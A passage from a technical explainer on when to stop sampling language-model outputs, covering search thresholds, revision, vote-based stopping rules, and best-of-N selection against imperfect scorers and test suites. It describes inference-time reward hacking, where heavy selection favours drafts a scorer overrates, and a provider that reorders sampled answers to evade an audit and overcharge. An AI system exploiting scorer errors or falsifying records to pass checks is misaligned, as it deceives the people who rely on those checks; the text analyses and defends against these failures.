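Being allowed to choose an option without inspecting it can reverse the order in which several options should be inspected. In Doval's example, a student has offers from two schools and can visit each for 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. If the student may choose only a school they have visited, they should visit A first. If they may also choose an unvisited school, they should visit B first and accept A unseen if B turns out to be worth 0. The second strategy raises the average net value from 2.56 to 2.63.

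Finding the best policy for many options of this kind is NP-hard. Fisch and colleagues simplify the problem by reserving at most one model as the uninspected choice. They simulate the search with no model reserved and with each model reserved in turn, then use the plan with the best average result.

### Paying for a better prediction

Their router chooses a model before any model has produced a complete answer. It starts with a prediction that takes little compute, based on how well each model handled similar past prompts. It can then use more compute to get a more accurate prediction, such as one from a small model that reads the first 20 tokens of a candidate's reasoning. In this version of Pandora's problem, opening a box means getting the more accurate prediction.

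The router assumes that the better predictions follow a bell curve, given the cheap ones. A hard prompt tends to lower the predictions for all models, so the router recalculates the remaining thresholds each time it buys a better prediction. The table gives the average quality lost by choosing the wrong model plus the cost of the extra predictions, so lower numbers are better. The results are averages over a range of prediction costs.

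| Rule for buying better predictions | Mathematics, 2 models | Questions with document search, 3 models | General benchmarks, over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Always | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| When the cheap predictions are close | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Pandora's Router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The router clearly helped with document search, but with over 100 models it was only 0.007 better than never requesting predictions. The close-call rule did nearly as well as the router in two of the three tests, but Fisch and colleagues set its total number of requests to match the router's, so it didn't have to work out how many to make.

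### Revising a draft or starting again

The threshold for independent draws doesn't apply to revision, because each revised draft depends on the one before it. Whether to continue therefore depends on the state of the current draft. A program that fails a single test may need only a small correction, while revising one built on a misunderstanding may waste time.

The *Gittins index* extends thresholds to processes that change state as someone works on them. Dumitriu, Tetali and Winkler (2003), in *On Playing Golf with Two Balls*, use a version called the *grade*, for a player who pays for each step and needs only one of several processes to reach its target. Suppose the player could quit at any time by paying a fee. The grade of a process is the fee at which quitting now is as good as taking another step. They prove that the best policy is always to advance the process with the lowest grade.

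In their example, tokens stand at positions 2 and 5 on a line numbered from 0 to 5, and the goal is to get either one to 3. The player pays $1 to move a token of their choice one step in a random direction, except that a token at either end of the line can move only inwards. Reaching the goal costs an average of $5 using only the token at 2, and $4 using only the token at 5. Moving the token at 2 once, then switching to the other if the first move goes the wrong way, lowers the average to $3.

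The grade can also be calculated as the average cost of reaching the target if the process could return to its current state for free whenever it moved to a state with a higher grade. For a program, returning to the start means discarding the draft and writing a new one.

Suppose 30% of the cheap model's programs pass every test, 20% fail one test, and 50% fail most of them. A new program costs 0.02 and a revision costs 0.01. Revising a program that fails one test fixes it 40% of the time and otherwise makes it fail most tests. Revising a program that fails most tests fixes it 5% of the time and otherwise leaves it just as bad.

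| Current state | Grade |
|---|---|
| Program fails one test | 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025 |
| No program yet | 0.022 / 0.38 = 0.058 |
| Program fails most tests | 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20 |

In the middle row, the airline should revise a near miss once and start again after any other failure. Each new start then costs 0.02, plus 0.01 for a revision one time in five, and leads to a pass 38% of the time. This policy nets 0.942, compared with 0.933 if the airline never revises and 0.854 if it keeps revising its first program until it passes.

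The same method covers drafts that go through several stages of checking. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, describes boxes that need a rough estimate first and then a precise one that takes more effort. However, the index rule assumes there is no penalty for switching between processes. *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) uses approximate methods when there is one. With language models, the penalty might be the computation a second model needs to read a long conversation from the beginning.

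With numerical scores, the airline must also keep the best earlier version, because a revision can make a draft worse. Suppose a revision carries a penalty of 0.02 and is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.10. After the penalty, the revision gains 0.03 on average if the airline can return to the earlier version, but loses 0.02 if the revision overwrites it.

### How much revision helps in practice

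Revision often changes nothing. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct their solutions to mathematics problems, or to copy them unchanged if they found no error. The first revision was identical to the original in 49% of cases. They also removed randomness from the revision step, so revising an unchanged solution again with the same prompt would give the same result. When a solution comes back unchanged, their method replaces it with a new attempt.

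The rule identifies wasted revisions without a scorer, though an unchanged solution may still be wrong. On the MATH500 benchmark, the method reached 84.6% accuracy. A version that didn't start new attempts reached 81.5% but used less computation.

Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. With the same computation, the method was as accurate as voting among newly generated solutions on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and up to 7.3 points less accurate on the other two. Its main advantage was speed. On a subset of MATH500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting, because it can check the unchanged parts of a solution in parallel.

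Asking a model whether its draft needs revision can also end the process too early. *ATLAS* (2026) describes an experiment with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own draft and revises it until the criticism is favourable. On most questions, the model accepted its first draft.

### Abandoning an attempt midway

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one attempt, and the airline doesn't have to pay for all of them if the attempt is going badly. Weitzman left this option out of his model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, estimate at several checkpoints how much an attempt is likely to improve on the best result already saved:

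E[ max(Y − r, 0), given the steps so far ]

Y is the score the attempt could still reach, and r is the best score saved so far across all attempts. An attempt heading for 0.60 is useful if r is 0.20 but not if r is 0.70.

GainCtrl predicts this gain from the agent's actions and simple statistics by averaging the predictions of many decision trees trained on completed attempts. If the predicted gain is at or below a fixed threshold, GainCtrl abandons the attempt and starts a new one, up to a maximum number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues choose the threshold that saves the most tokens on validation tasks while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. Each prediction takes about 7 to 12 milliseconds on one processor thread.

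GainCtrl was tested by replaying 27,000 recorded attempts by three language models at simulated online shopping, science experiments and household tasks. With up to 15 attempts per task and an allowed quality loss of 2%, it used 37% to 73% fewer tokens than running every attempt in full. It kept 95.5% to 98.8% of the quality, and the loss on new tasks exceeded 2% in six of the nine combinations of model and environment.

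Comparing the two methods at the same target quality is fairer, because the one that runs every attempt in full can also use a lower limit on attempts. GainCtrl still saved 37% to 70% of the tokens in eight of the nine combinations, but only about 2% in the other. These figures leave out the resources needed to run and reset the environment, which could be considerable for a booking system. The fixed threshold also does not account for how many tokens the rest of the attempt would use. A Gittins index would give a gain of 0.05 a higher value if it took two further steps rather than twenty.

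### How agents stop on their own

An agent could in principle make these decisions itself, but current agents do so poorly. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on questions using a search tool that was sometimes made to return irrelevant paragraphs. Each agent could take eight actions. When the tool was failing, the agents whose assessments were recorded called 97% to 100% of its results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

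Continuing was often a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the program running the agent forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

Better instructions helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues told the models about the eight-action limit, the smaller ones mostly waited until the last action to answer. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches with a failing tool but didn't improve their success. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt also had limited effect, and showing the agents a running count of useless results didn't get them to use it to decide when to stop.

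Enforcing the rule from outside worked better. After five consecutive results that the agent called useless, the program allowed it only to answer. This raised every agent's success when the tool was failing, and the stopping point stayed the same when the limit doubled. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rose from 50% to 60% across working, failing and recovering tools. However, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, did better when told the limit (33%) than under the enforced rule (24%), so stopping after five useless results isn't best for every agent.

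Agents can also stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the attempts examined. *DoGBench* also cites evidence that models may stop based on superficial cues, such as the number of turns, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

An outside program can also limit which tools an agent gets. Weitzman's rule doesn't fit this decision because a task may need several tools together, not just the best one. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking tools by usefulness isn't enough when their costs differ. If one tool adds 0.30 and costs 0.36 while another adds 0.20 and costs 0.12, the agent should get only the second, but any cut-off on usefulness that includes the second also includes the first. The paper's program learns how far down a ranked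 list to go by comparing the payoff from stopping at each point with the best payoff from continuing. In simulated customer service for a shop, it gave the agent 4.4 tools on average instead of seven, with a similar success rate. A simpler cut-off on usefulness per unit of cost remained competitive when tool costs were relatively low.

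## Stopping when answers are chosen by vote

Suppose the airline has decided that it owes the customer compensation and asks the model how much. Each draw ends in an amount, such as $400 or $600. The airline has no scorer that can judge an amount, but it can see whether two amounts match. It can draw several answers and return the most frequent one, a method called *self-consistency*. The method works if correct reasoning repeatedly leads to the same amount while mistakes lead to many different ones.

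Each draw is now a vote, so one good draw is no longer a reason to stop. Further draws matter only if they could change which answer leads. If the limit is nine draws and the count after six is 5–1, the last three can't change the leader, so the airline can stop without affecting the result. If the count is 5–4 and the limit is 15, the remaining six draws could easily put the other answer ahead.

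Waiting until no other answer can catch up with the leading one wastes samples when a change of leader is possible but very unlikely. Most stopping rules instead estimate the probability that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often if sampled forever, and stop when that probability is high enough.

### A rule based on two counts

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a widely used version, the Beta rule, which uses only the votes for the two most frequent answers. Let q be the leader's true share of those votes. The rule starts with every q between 0 and 1 equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, q follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. The rule stops sampling when the probability that q exceeds one half reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.

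This probability equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. At 5–1, that means at most five heads in seven tosses, which has probability 0.938, so the airline draws again. One more vote for the leader raises the probability to 0.965 and ends the search. At 5–4 the probability is only 0.623, and the leader would need six more votes in a row to end the search.

The airline may know more than this even prior assumes. Suppose the model split 90/10 between two amounts on 80% of past questions, and 60/40 on the rest. If w is the share of past questions with a given split and p is the larger share in that split, the probability that the leader is the true favourite is

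Σ w·p^v₁·(1 − p)^v₂ / Σ w·[ p^v₁·(1 − p)^v₂ + p^v₂·(1 − p)^v₁ ]

Both sums run over the two kinds of question.

| Votes | Even prior | Prior from past questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
| 4–0 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| 5–1 | 0.938 | 0.977 |
| 5–4 | 0.623 | 0.622 |
| 10–4 | 0.941 | 0.956 |

At a 95% level, the airline can now stop at a 5–1 vote, or after three identical answers instead of four. The past record doesn't help at a 5–4 vote, because those votes raise the chance that this is a 60/40 question from 20% to 93%.

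The chosen level does not guarantee a limit on errors, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) notes for the Beta rule. Checking after every draw gives the less common answer repeated chances to reach the cut-off by luck. If the true split is 55/45, the less common answer reaches the cut-off within seven draws 5.9% of the time. Rules with a proven limit are slower. PPR-1v1, for example, needs eight identical answers to keep the error below 5% when there are two possible answers.

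### Why the two largest counts are enough

With more than two possible answers, an exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the model's most probable answer, second most probable answer and so on. For ten answers, there are about 3.6 million ways. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, track only the two largest counts and group the other votes together. They assume that the model's answer probabilities are known, but not which probability belongs to which answer. Under that assumption, they prove that this shortcut needs no more draws than the exact calculation as the required confidence approaches 100%.

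The reason is that the likeliest mistake is a swap between the leader and the runner-up. If their true shares are p₁ and p₂, each vote for the leader multiplies the odds against a swap by p₁/p₂, and each vote for the runner-up divides them by the same amount. Votes for other answers leave those odds unchanged. To reduce the chance of error to δ, the airline therefore needs about

ln(1/δ) / [ (p₁ − p₂) · ln(p₁/p₂) ]

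draws on average. For shares of 50% and 20% and a 1% chance of error, that is 17 draws. For shares of 40% and 30%, it is 160.

Huang and colleagues simulated a question with eight possible answers, where the top two had shares of 50% and 20%. At 99% confidence, the shortcut and the exact calculation both took 18.1 draws on average. Tracking only the leading answer's count took 22.4, and the Beta rule, which wasn't given the shares, took 44.1.

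The runner-up's count matters even more when the shares are uncertain. Suppose the top two answers have shares of either 51% and 10% or 49% and 48%. The leader gets about half the votes in both cases, so its count barely distinguishes a clear win from a near tie. If the true shares are 51% and 10%, a rule that tracks only the leader eventually needs over 80 times as many draws as a rule with no prior. At very high confidence, a rule that tracks both counts still needs fewer draws than one with no prior, although it may no longer match the exact calculation.

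### What the rules save

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on stored answers from three models, with 40 answers per question. They treated the shares among those 40 as the true ones and drew new sequences from them. The prior came from 70% of the questions, and they tested it on the rest. These are the results at 99% confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Beta rule: draws | Beta rule: accuracy | Learned prior: draws | Learned prior: accuracy |
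|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.0 | 87.6% | 6.2 | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 86.0% | 5.1 | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12.0 | 90.0% | 9.1 | 89.3% |

The learned prior used 22% to 32% fewer draws than the Beta rule, but this overstates its advantage because the Beta rule finds the most frequent answer more often than its setting requires. For all three models, the Beta rule set to 95% found that answer at least as often as the learned prior set to 99%, and used fewer draws. The learned prior's main advantage here is that its stated confidence is closer to how often it actually finds the most frequent answer. On DisambiguationQA, a harder set, it took more draws than the Beta rule for GPT-4o mini even when both were set to 99% (14.2 against 12.6).

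Requiring high confidence also added little accuracy. Raising the Beta rule from 95% to 99% on CommonsenseQA took about 50% more draws and changed accuracy by +0.4, 0 and −0.4 points. At 95%, the learned prior stopped after a single answer for Qwen and GPT-4o mini, because their repeated answers to past questions had rarely differed. Its accuracy was 0.9 and 0.5 points lower, respectively, than that of the Beta rule, which took about five draws. At $0.002 per draw, each extra correct answer from the Beta rule cost roughly $1 to $1.60.

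*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) allows for answers that the model hasn't given yet. Its prior gives all unseen answers a combined weight of 0.3 of a draw. After each draw, the method generates 1,000 random sets of answer shares that fit the counts and finds how often the leading answer has the largest share. It multiplies the resulting odds by the number of distinct answers seen to get an approximate *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the votes support the leading answer. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a cut-off or after 100 draws.

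With the settings used in the experiments, a 5–1 vote gives a Bayes factor of about 29 and a 5–4 vote gives about 3. A 2–0 vote gives about 37, more than 5–1, because the prior assigns such a low probability to an unseen rival answer. With a low cut-off, sampling therefore often stops after two or three draws.

Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, then replayed them to test the stopping rule. For GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH500 problems, drawing an average of three answers under the rule was as accurate as always drawing ten, and an average of about ten was as accurate as always drawing 100. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of answers, because it stops early mostly on easy problems, whose answers tend to be short.

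Voting can be worthwhile even when a scorer is available. On the AIME 2025 competition, with five answers per problem from the same model, majority voting was right 85.4% of the time, while choosing with any of three reward models was right about 80% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 91.0%.

### When the favourite is wrong

All these rules are designed to find the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct amount is $600, and the model gives it on 40% of draws, $400 on 45%, and scattered amounts on the rest. A single draw is right 40% of the time, a vote among 100 draws about 29%, and a vote among 1,000 about 4%. Demanding more confidence requires more draws, which in this case makes the airline more likely to send the wrong amount.

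As draws increase, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the answer the model gives most often is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the *modal ceiling* in *When More Sampling Hurts*. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) found that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems, for both gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

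A gain in average accuracy can hide losses on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small, older models. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions, but large gains on a minority still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. Strong agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B's only 28.6%.

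Stronger models have fewer such questions, but their mistakes may agree more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Over all the problems, the two effects roughly cancelled. Giving confident answers more weight did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

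Adding votes from another model can help when more votes from the same model can't. Komiyama and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was right on 90.0% of the AIME 2025 problems. Pooling its votes with those of a weaker model raised this to 93.3%, a gain of one problem out of 30.

The airline can't tell from the votes alone whether the leading answer is wrong, so it needs some questions with known answers. It can run its stopping rule on a few hundred past claims that staff have checked, and compare the leading answer's accuracy with that of a single draw. If the leading answer is right on 85% of the claims where the rule gives 95% confidence, the airline should treat such answers as 85% reliable.

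### Providers who are paid per draw

An airline that buys the whole voting process from an outside provider faces another problem, because the provider earns more if it draws more answers. Qiu and colleagues show that the provider can overcharge even when it publishes the stopping rule and the full list of answers. The airline can check that the rule didn't call for an earlier stop, but the provider can get around this check by changing the order of the answers.

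Suppose the provider uses the Beta rule at 95% and the first four answers are all $600, so it should stop. Instead, it draws a fifth answer, which is $400, and places it before the last $600. The list now reads 600, 600, 600, 400, 600, and no point in it satisfies the rule, since the count goes from 3–0 to 3–1 and then 4–1. Two more votes for $600 can then bring the count to 6–1, which satisfies the rule. The airline pays for seven draws instead of four, and each one looks necessary. If the fifth answer had been another $600, reordering would not have hidden the earlier stopping point, so the provider would have discarded that answer and reported the original four.

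Qiu and colleagues tested the method on stored answers, using the Beta rule at 95%. For Llama-3.2-3B on AIME problems, the provider added a median of five answers per question and an average of 101, because a few close votes allowed hundreds or thousands of extra draws. On the easier GSM8K problems, the median was zero and the average was 13.5.

These figures are what remained after the provider took care to pass an audit. The audit compares how likely a reported list is under this manipulation with how likely it is under honest sampling. The ratio simplifies to

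(number of honest lists that the provider could have started from) × (probability of the last answer)

The auditor flags a list if the ratio reaches 10, which keeps the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider at or below 10%. For the seven-answer list above, the original list could have been the same seven answers or four answers of $600. If the model gives $600 on 80% of draws, the ratio is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, too low to flag. The provider can also calculate the ratio and stop adding answers before it reaches 10.

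The auditor can strengthen the audit by multiplying the ratios across questions and flagging the provider if the product ever reaches 10. The limit on false accusations stays the same. Five lists with a ratio of 1.6 would be enough to flag the provider. But a list of just four identical answers has a ratio of 0.8 and lowers the product, so a careful provider can track the product and cheat only when it would stay below 10. The simplest protection is for the airline to buy answers one at a time and apply the stopping rule itself.

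A provider can use the same trick when a score decides when to stop. Suppose the rule accepts the first draft scoring at or above the 90th percentile. When a draft passes, the provider can hold it back and insert new drafts before it until another one passes. This adds an average of nine drafts to a search that should average ten. Qiu and colleagues tried a similar rule with a cut-off of 1.25 times the median reward, and the provider could again add drafts without breaking the rule.

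No equivalent audit exists yet for scores. If exactly one draft in ten passed for every letter, the airline could check whether searches averaged ten drafts. But with a raw reward cut-off, the pass rate differs between prompts, so a long search might only mean that the letter was hard to write. An audit would have to judge whether the whole sequence of scores, including when one crosses the cut-off, is plausible for that prompt. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to do this and how much a provider could overcharge under such rules.

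## When the scorer is wrong

A draft can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so choosing the highest score favours overrated drafts as well as good ones. Suppose true quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of eight drafts then scores 2.0 above the mean, with half of that coming from quality and half from overrating. With 100 drafts, the top score averages 3.5 above the mean, and the overrating grows from 1.0 to 1.8. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

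Selection can still help when the scorer overrates drafts. In this example, the best-scoring of 100 drafts is better than the best-scoring of eight. But each further draft adds less quality than the scores suggest, so an airline that treats scores as exact measures of quality draws too many. If each draft costs 0.05, it accepts only the top 8% of scores, makes 12.8 drafts on average and expects to net 2.0, but actually nets 0.68. It should instead count only half of a score's distance from the mean as quality, which would lead it to accept the top 14%, make 7.2 drafts on average and net 0.77.

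### True quality at each percentile

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of drafts at score percentile u. The best of N drafts falls below percentile u with probability u^N, so its percentile has density N·u^(N−1). The average true quality of best-of-N is therefore

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

A rule that accepts the first draft above percentile t is equally likely to stop anywhere between t and 1. Its average true quality is the average of Q over that range:

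A(t) = (1/(1 − t)) · ∫ₜ¹ Q(u) du

Suppose Q equals the percentile up to the 90th, then falls linearly from 0.90 to 0.30 at the 100th. This might happen if the scorer gives generous letters high scores, and the most generous ones promise refunds the airline doesn't owe.

| Average number of drafts | True quality, best-of-N | True quality, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.680 |
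| 5 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.646 | 0.600 |
| 32 | 0.475 | 0.394 |
| 100 | 0.359 | 0.330 |

With 100 drafts, both methods do worse than sending the first draft. This would not show in the scores, because the average top score keeps rising.

More selection can lower true quality only if Q falls somewhere, and under heavy selection only the top of Q matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show this with a formula for the effect of one more draft:

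V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The extra draft moves the choice past level u only if the first N drafts all fall below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one lands above it, which has probability 1 − u. Both events are most likely to occur together when u is near N/(N + 1), so the effect of an eleventh draft (N = 10) depends mainly on Q around the 91st percentile.

Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises and then falls, the airline can stop increasing N as soon as one more draft fails to raise true quality. For some Q, V(N) has more than one turning point, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim that it never does. For example, if Q is 0 below the median, 0.5 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.1 from there to the 99.9th and 0.6 above that, best-of-N improves, gets worse and then improves again as N grows.

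A scoring fault confined to the top 0.1% of drafts can affect best-of-10 about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Good results with 32 drafts are therefore weak evidence about results with 1,000.

### How the errors are distributed

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that equal true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an independent error. An extremely high score could come from a good draft with a large error or a bad draft with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

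Suppose half of all drafts are right and worth 1, and the rest are wrong and worth 0. The table shows the chance that a draft with a given score is right, for three distributions of the scorer's error, each with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails. The Student-t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has heavy tails, so huge errors are much more common.

| Score | Bell-shaped errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
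|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With bell-shaped errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a right draft, so best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, an error one point larger is always 2.7 times rarer, and accuracy levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed errors, 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so an extreme score is almost useless for judging a draft, and best-of-N eventually does no better on average than a single draft. For the Student-t errors in the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11.

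Bell-shaped errors can also cause harm if they vary more for wrong drafts than for right ones. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 for right drafts and 2 for wrong ones. A draft that scores 2 is right 67% of the time, but this falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 14% at a score of 4. As N grows, best-of-N comes to choose a wrong draft almost every time, which is far worse than choosing at random.

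Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 draws. True quality never clearly fell with bell-shaped or Laplace errors of constant spread. It fell in every simulation with Student-t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall. When errors were larger for bad outputs, quality clearly fell in four of six simulations, and in one of them it dropped below that of random choice. In one simulation where quality fell, the scorer still ranked pairs of draws correctly 83% of the time.

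### How often this happens with real reward models

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Each prompt had 32 responses already marked right or wrong. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of responses was right at least as often as the average response. It was right less often in the other six, all of which used MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

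With the Eurus-RM-7B reward model, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at two draws and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Three other reward models made accuracy worse from the second draw on. By 32 draws, accuracy had fallen 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, the largest of the three, and 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B. Such failures were rare but could be severe, even with a large reward model.

Gui and colleagues also caused a failure on mathematics by giving the reward model, Tulu-3 8B, the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four draws and was 6 points lower at 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when a placeholder replaced each question, so the unfamiliar input format may have been part of the problem. An airline should therefore check that its scorer receives letters in the same format as the scorer's training data.

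### Setting a cap from labelled drafts

The audit that Gui and colleagues propose needs a pool of scored drafts whose true quality is known. For the airline, that could mean having staff grade 32 drafts for each of several hundred past letters. It would then split the letters into two halves and do the following:

1. In one half, compare the average quality of each letter's four highest-scoring drafts with the average of all 32.
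2. If the top four are worse, calculate the true quality of best-of-N for several values of N, and take the best one as the cap.
3. Check on the other half that the cap improves quality.

The formula for the average best-of-N result from a stored pool also works here if the drafts are sorted by score and each score is then replaced by the draft's true quality.

For the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, because most needed no cap. *Soft best-of-N*, which picks a draft at random but favours higher-ranked ones, did almost as well after similar tuning.

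Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the audit did. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, predicted this poorly. Unlike ranking accuracy, the audit also gives the number of draws at which quality starts to fall, but it can't rule out a decline with more draws than the pool contains.

Khalaf and colleagues find the best N with a program called HedgeTune, which solves

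∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the rate at which true quality changes with N. In the airline example, it is zero at N = 5.3, so the cap is five drafts. HedgeTune can also tune how strongly soft best-of-N favours high scores.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the scorer's preferences within the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more draws, well-tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also tested small trained reward models, using a larger reward model to supply the "true" scores. HedgeTune found the peak in these scores when there was one, but these tests can't measure how well the larger model's scores match what people want.

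HedgeTune doesn't account for the cost of drafts, so the airline should subtract c·N from true quality before looking for the peak. The airline can also grade fewer drafts by focusing on those with high scores. If it plans to set a threshold at the 90th percentile, it can grade one draft above that level for each of 400 letters and estimate the accuracy of such drafts to within about five percentage points. With random grading, it would need to grade about 4,000 drafts for the same precision.

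### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Suppose a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 20% of the model's programs are correct, then 18% of all its programs are correct and pass, while 8% are incorrect and pass. An accepted program therefore has a 69% chance (18/26) of being correct. On a harder task where only 2% of programs are correct, 1.8% are correct and pass, while 9.8% are incorrect and pass, so the chance falls to 16%.

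Resampling until something passes doesn't raise these figures. A program that passes on the fiftieth attempt at a task is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a right program within N attempts:

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that an attempt passes, and a is the chance that it passes and is right. On the easier task, the formula gives an 18% chance of accepting a right answer with one attempt, 54% with five and 66% with ten, and the limit is 69% however many attempts are allowed. On the harder task, the limit is 16%, whereas a perfect checker would reach 87% within 100 attempts.

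Reducing false passes is by far the best way to raise that limit. If the test suite passed every correct program, accuracy on the harder task would rise only from 16% to 17%. Reaching 69% would require cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

When tasks vary in difficulty, a late pass is weaker evidence that a program is right than an early one, because many failed attempts suggest that the task is hard. If the airline has equal numbers of the two kinds of task, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 53% of the time. That falls to 30% if the first pass comes on the eleventh attempt, and to 19% if it comes on the twenty-first. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the airline should give up after two failed attempts, even if attempts are free.

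Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this problem when many researchers hoped that repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones. They used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, and much more thorough tests to identify which passing programs were correct. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough ones more often. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even without counting the computation used.

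*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic checker had passed and rejected 28% of those for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language-model judges also rejected more solutions to the harder problems, but at most 24%, so an audit that relies on such judges may miss half of the false passes.

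A stronger generator can raise a checker's false-pass rate. Iyengar found that the standard tests for HumanEval, one of the two programming benchmarks, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This result is compatible with the earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that every right program passes. A passing program is then right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

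Reward models with a fixed cut-off have a similar problem that is easier to fix. At the same cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. So the airline should reset the cut-off whenever it changes the generator.

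### Adding judges or making them stricter

Taking a majority vote of several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Voting increases the share of accepted answers that are right only if it raises the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones.

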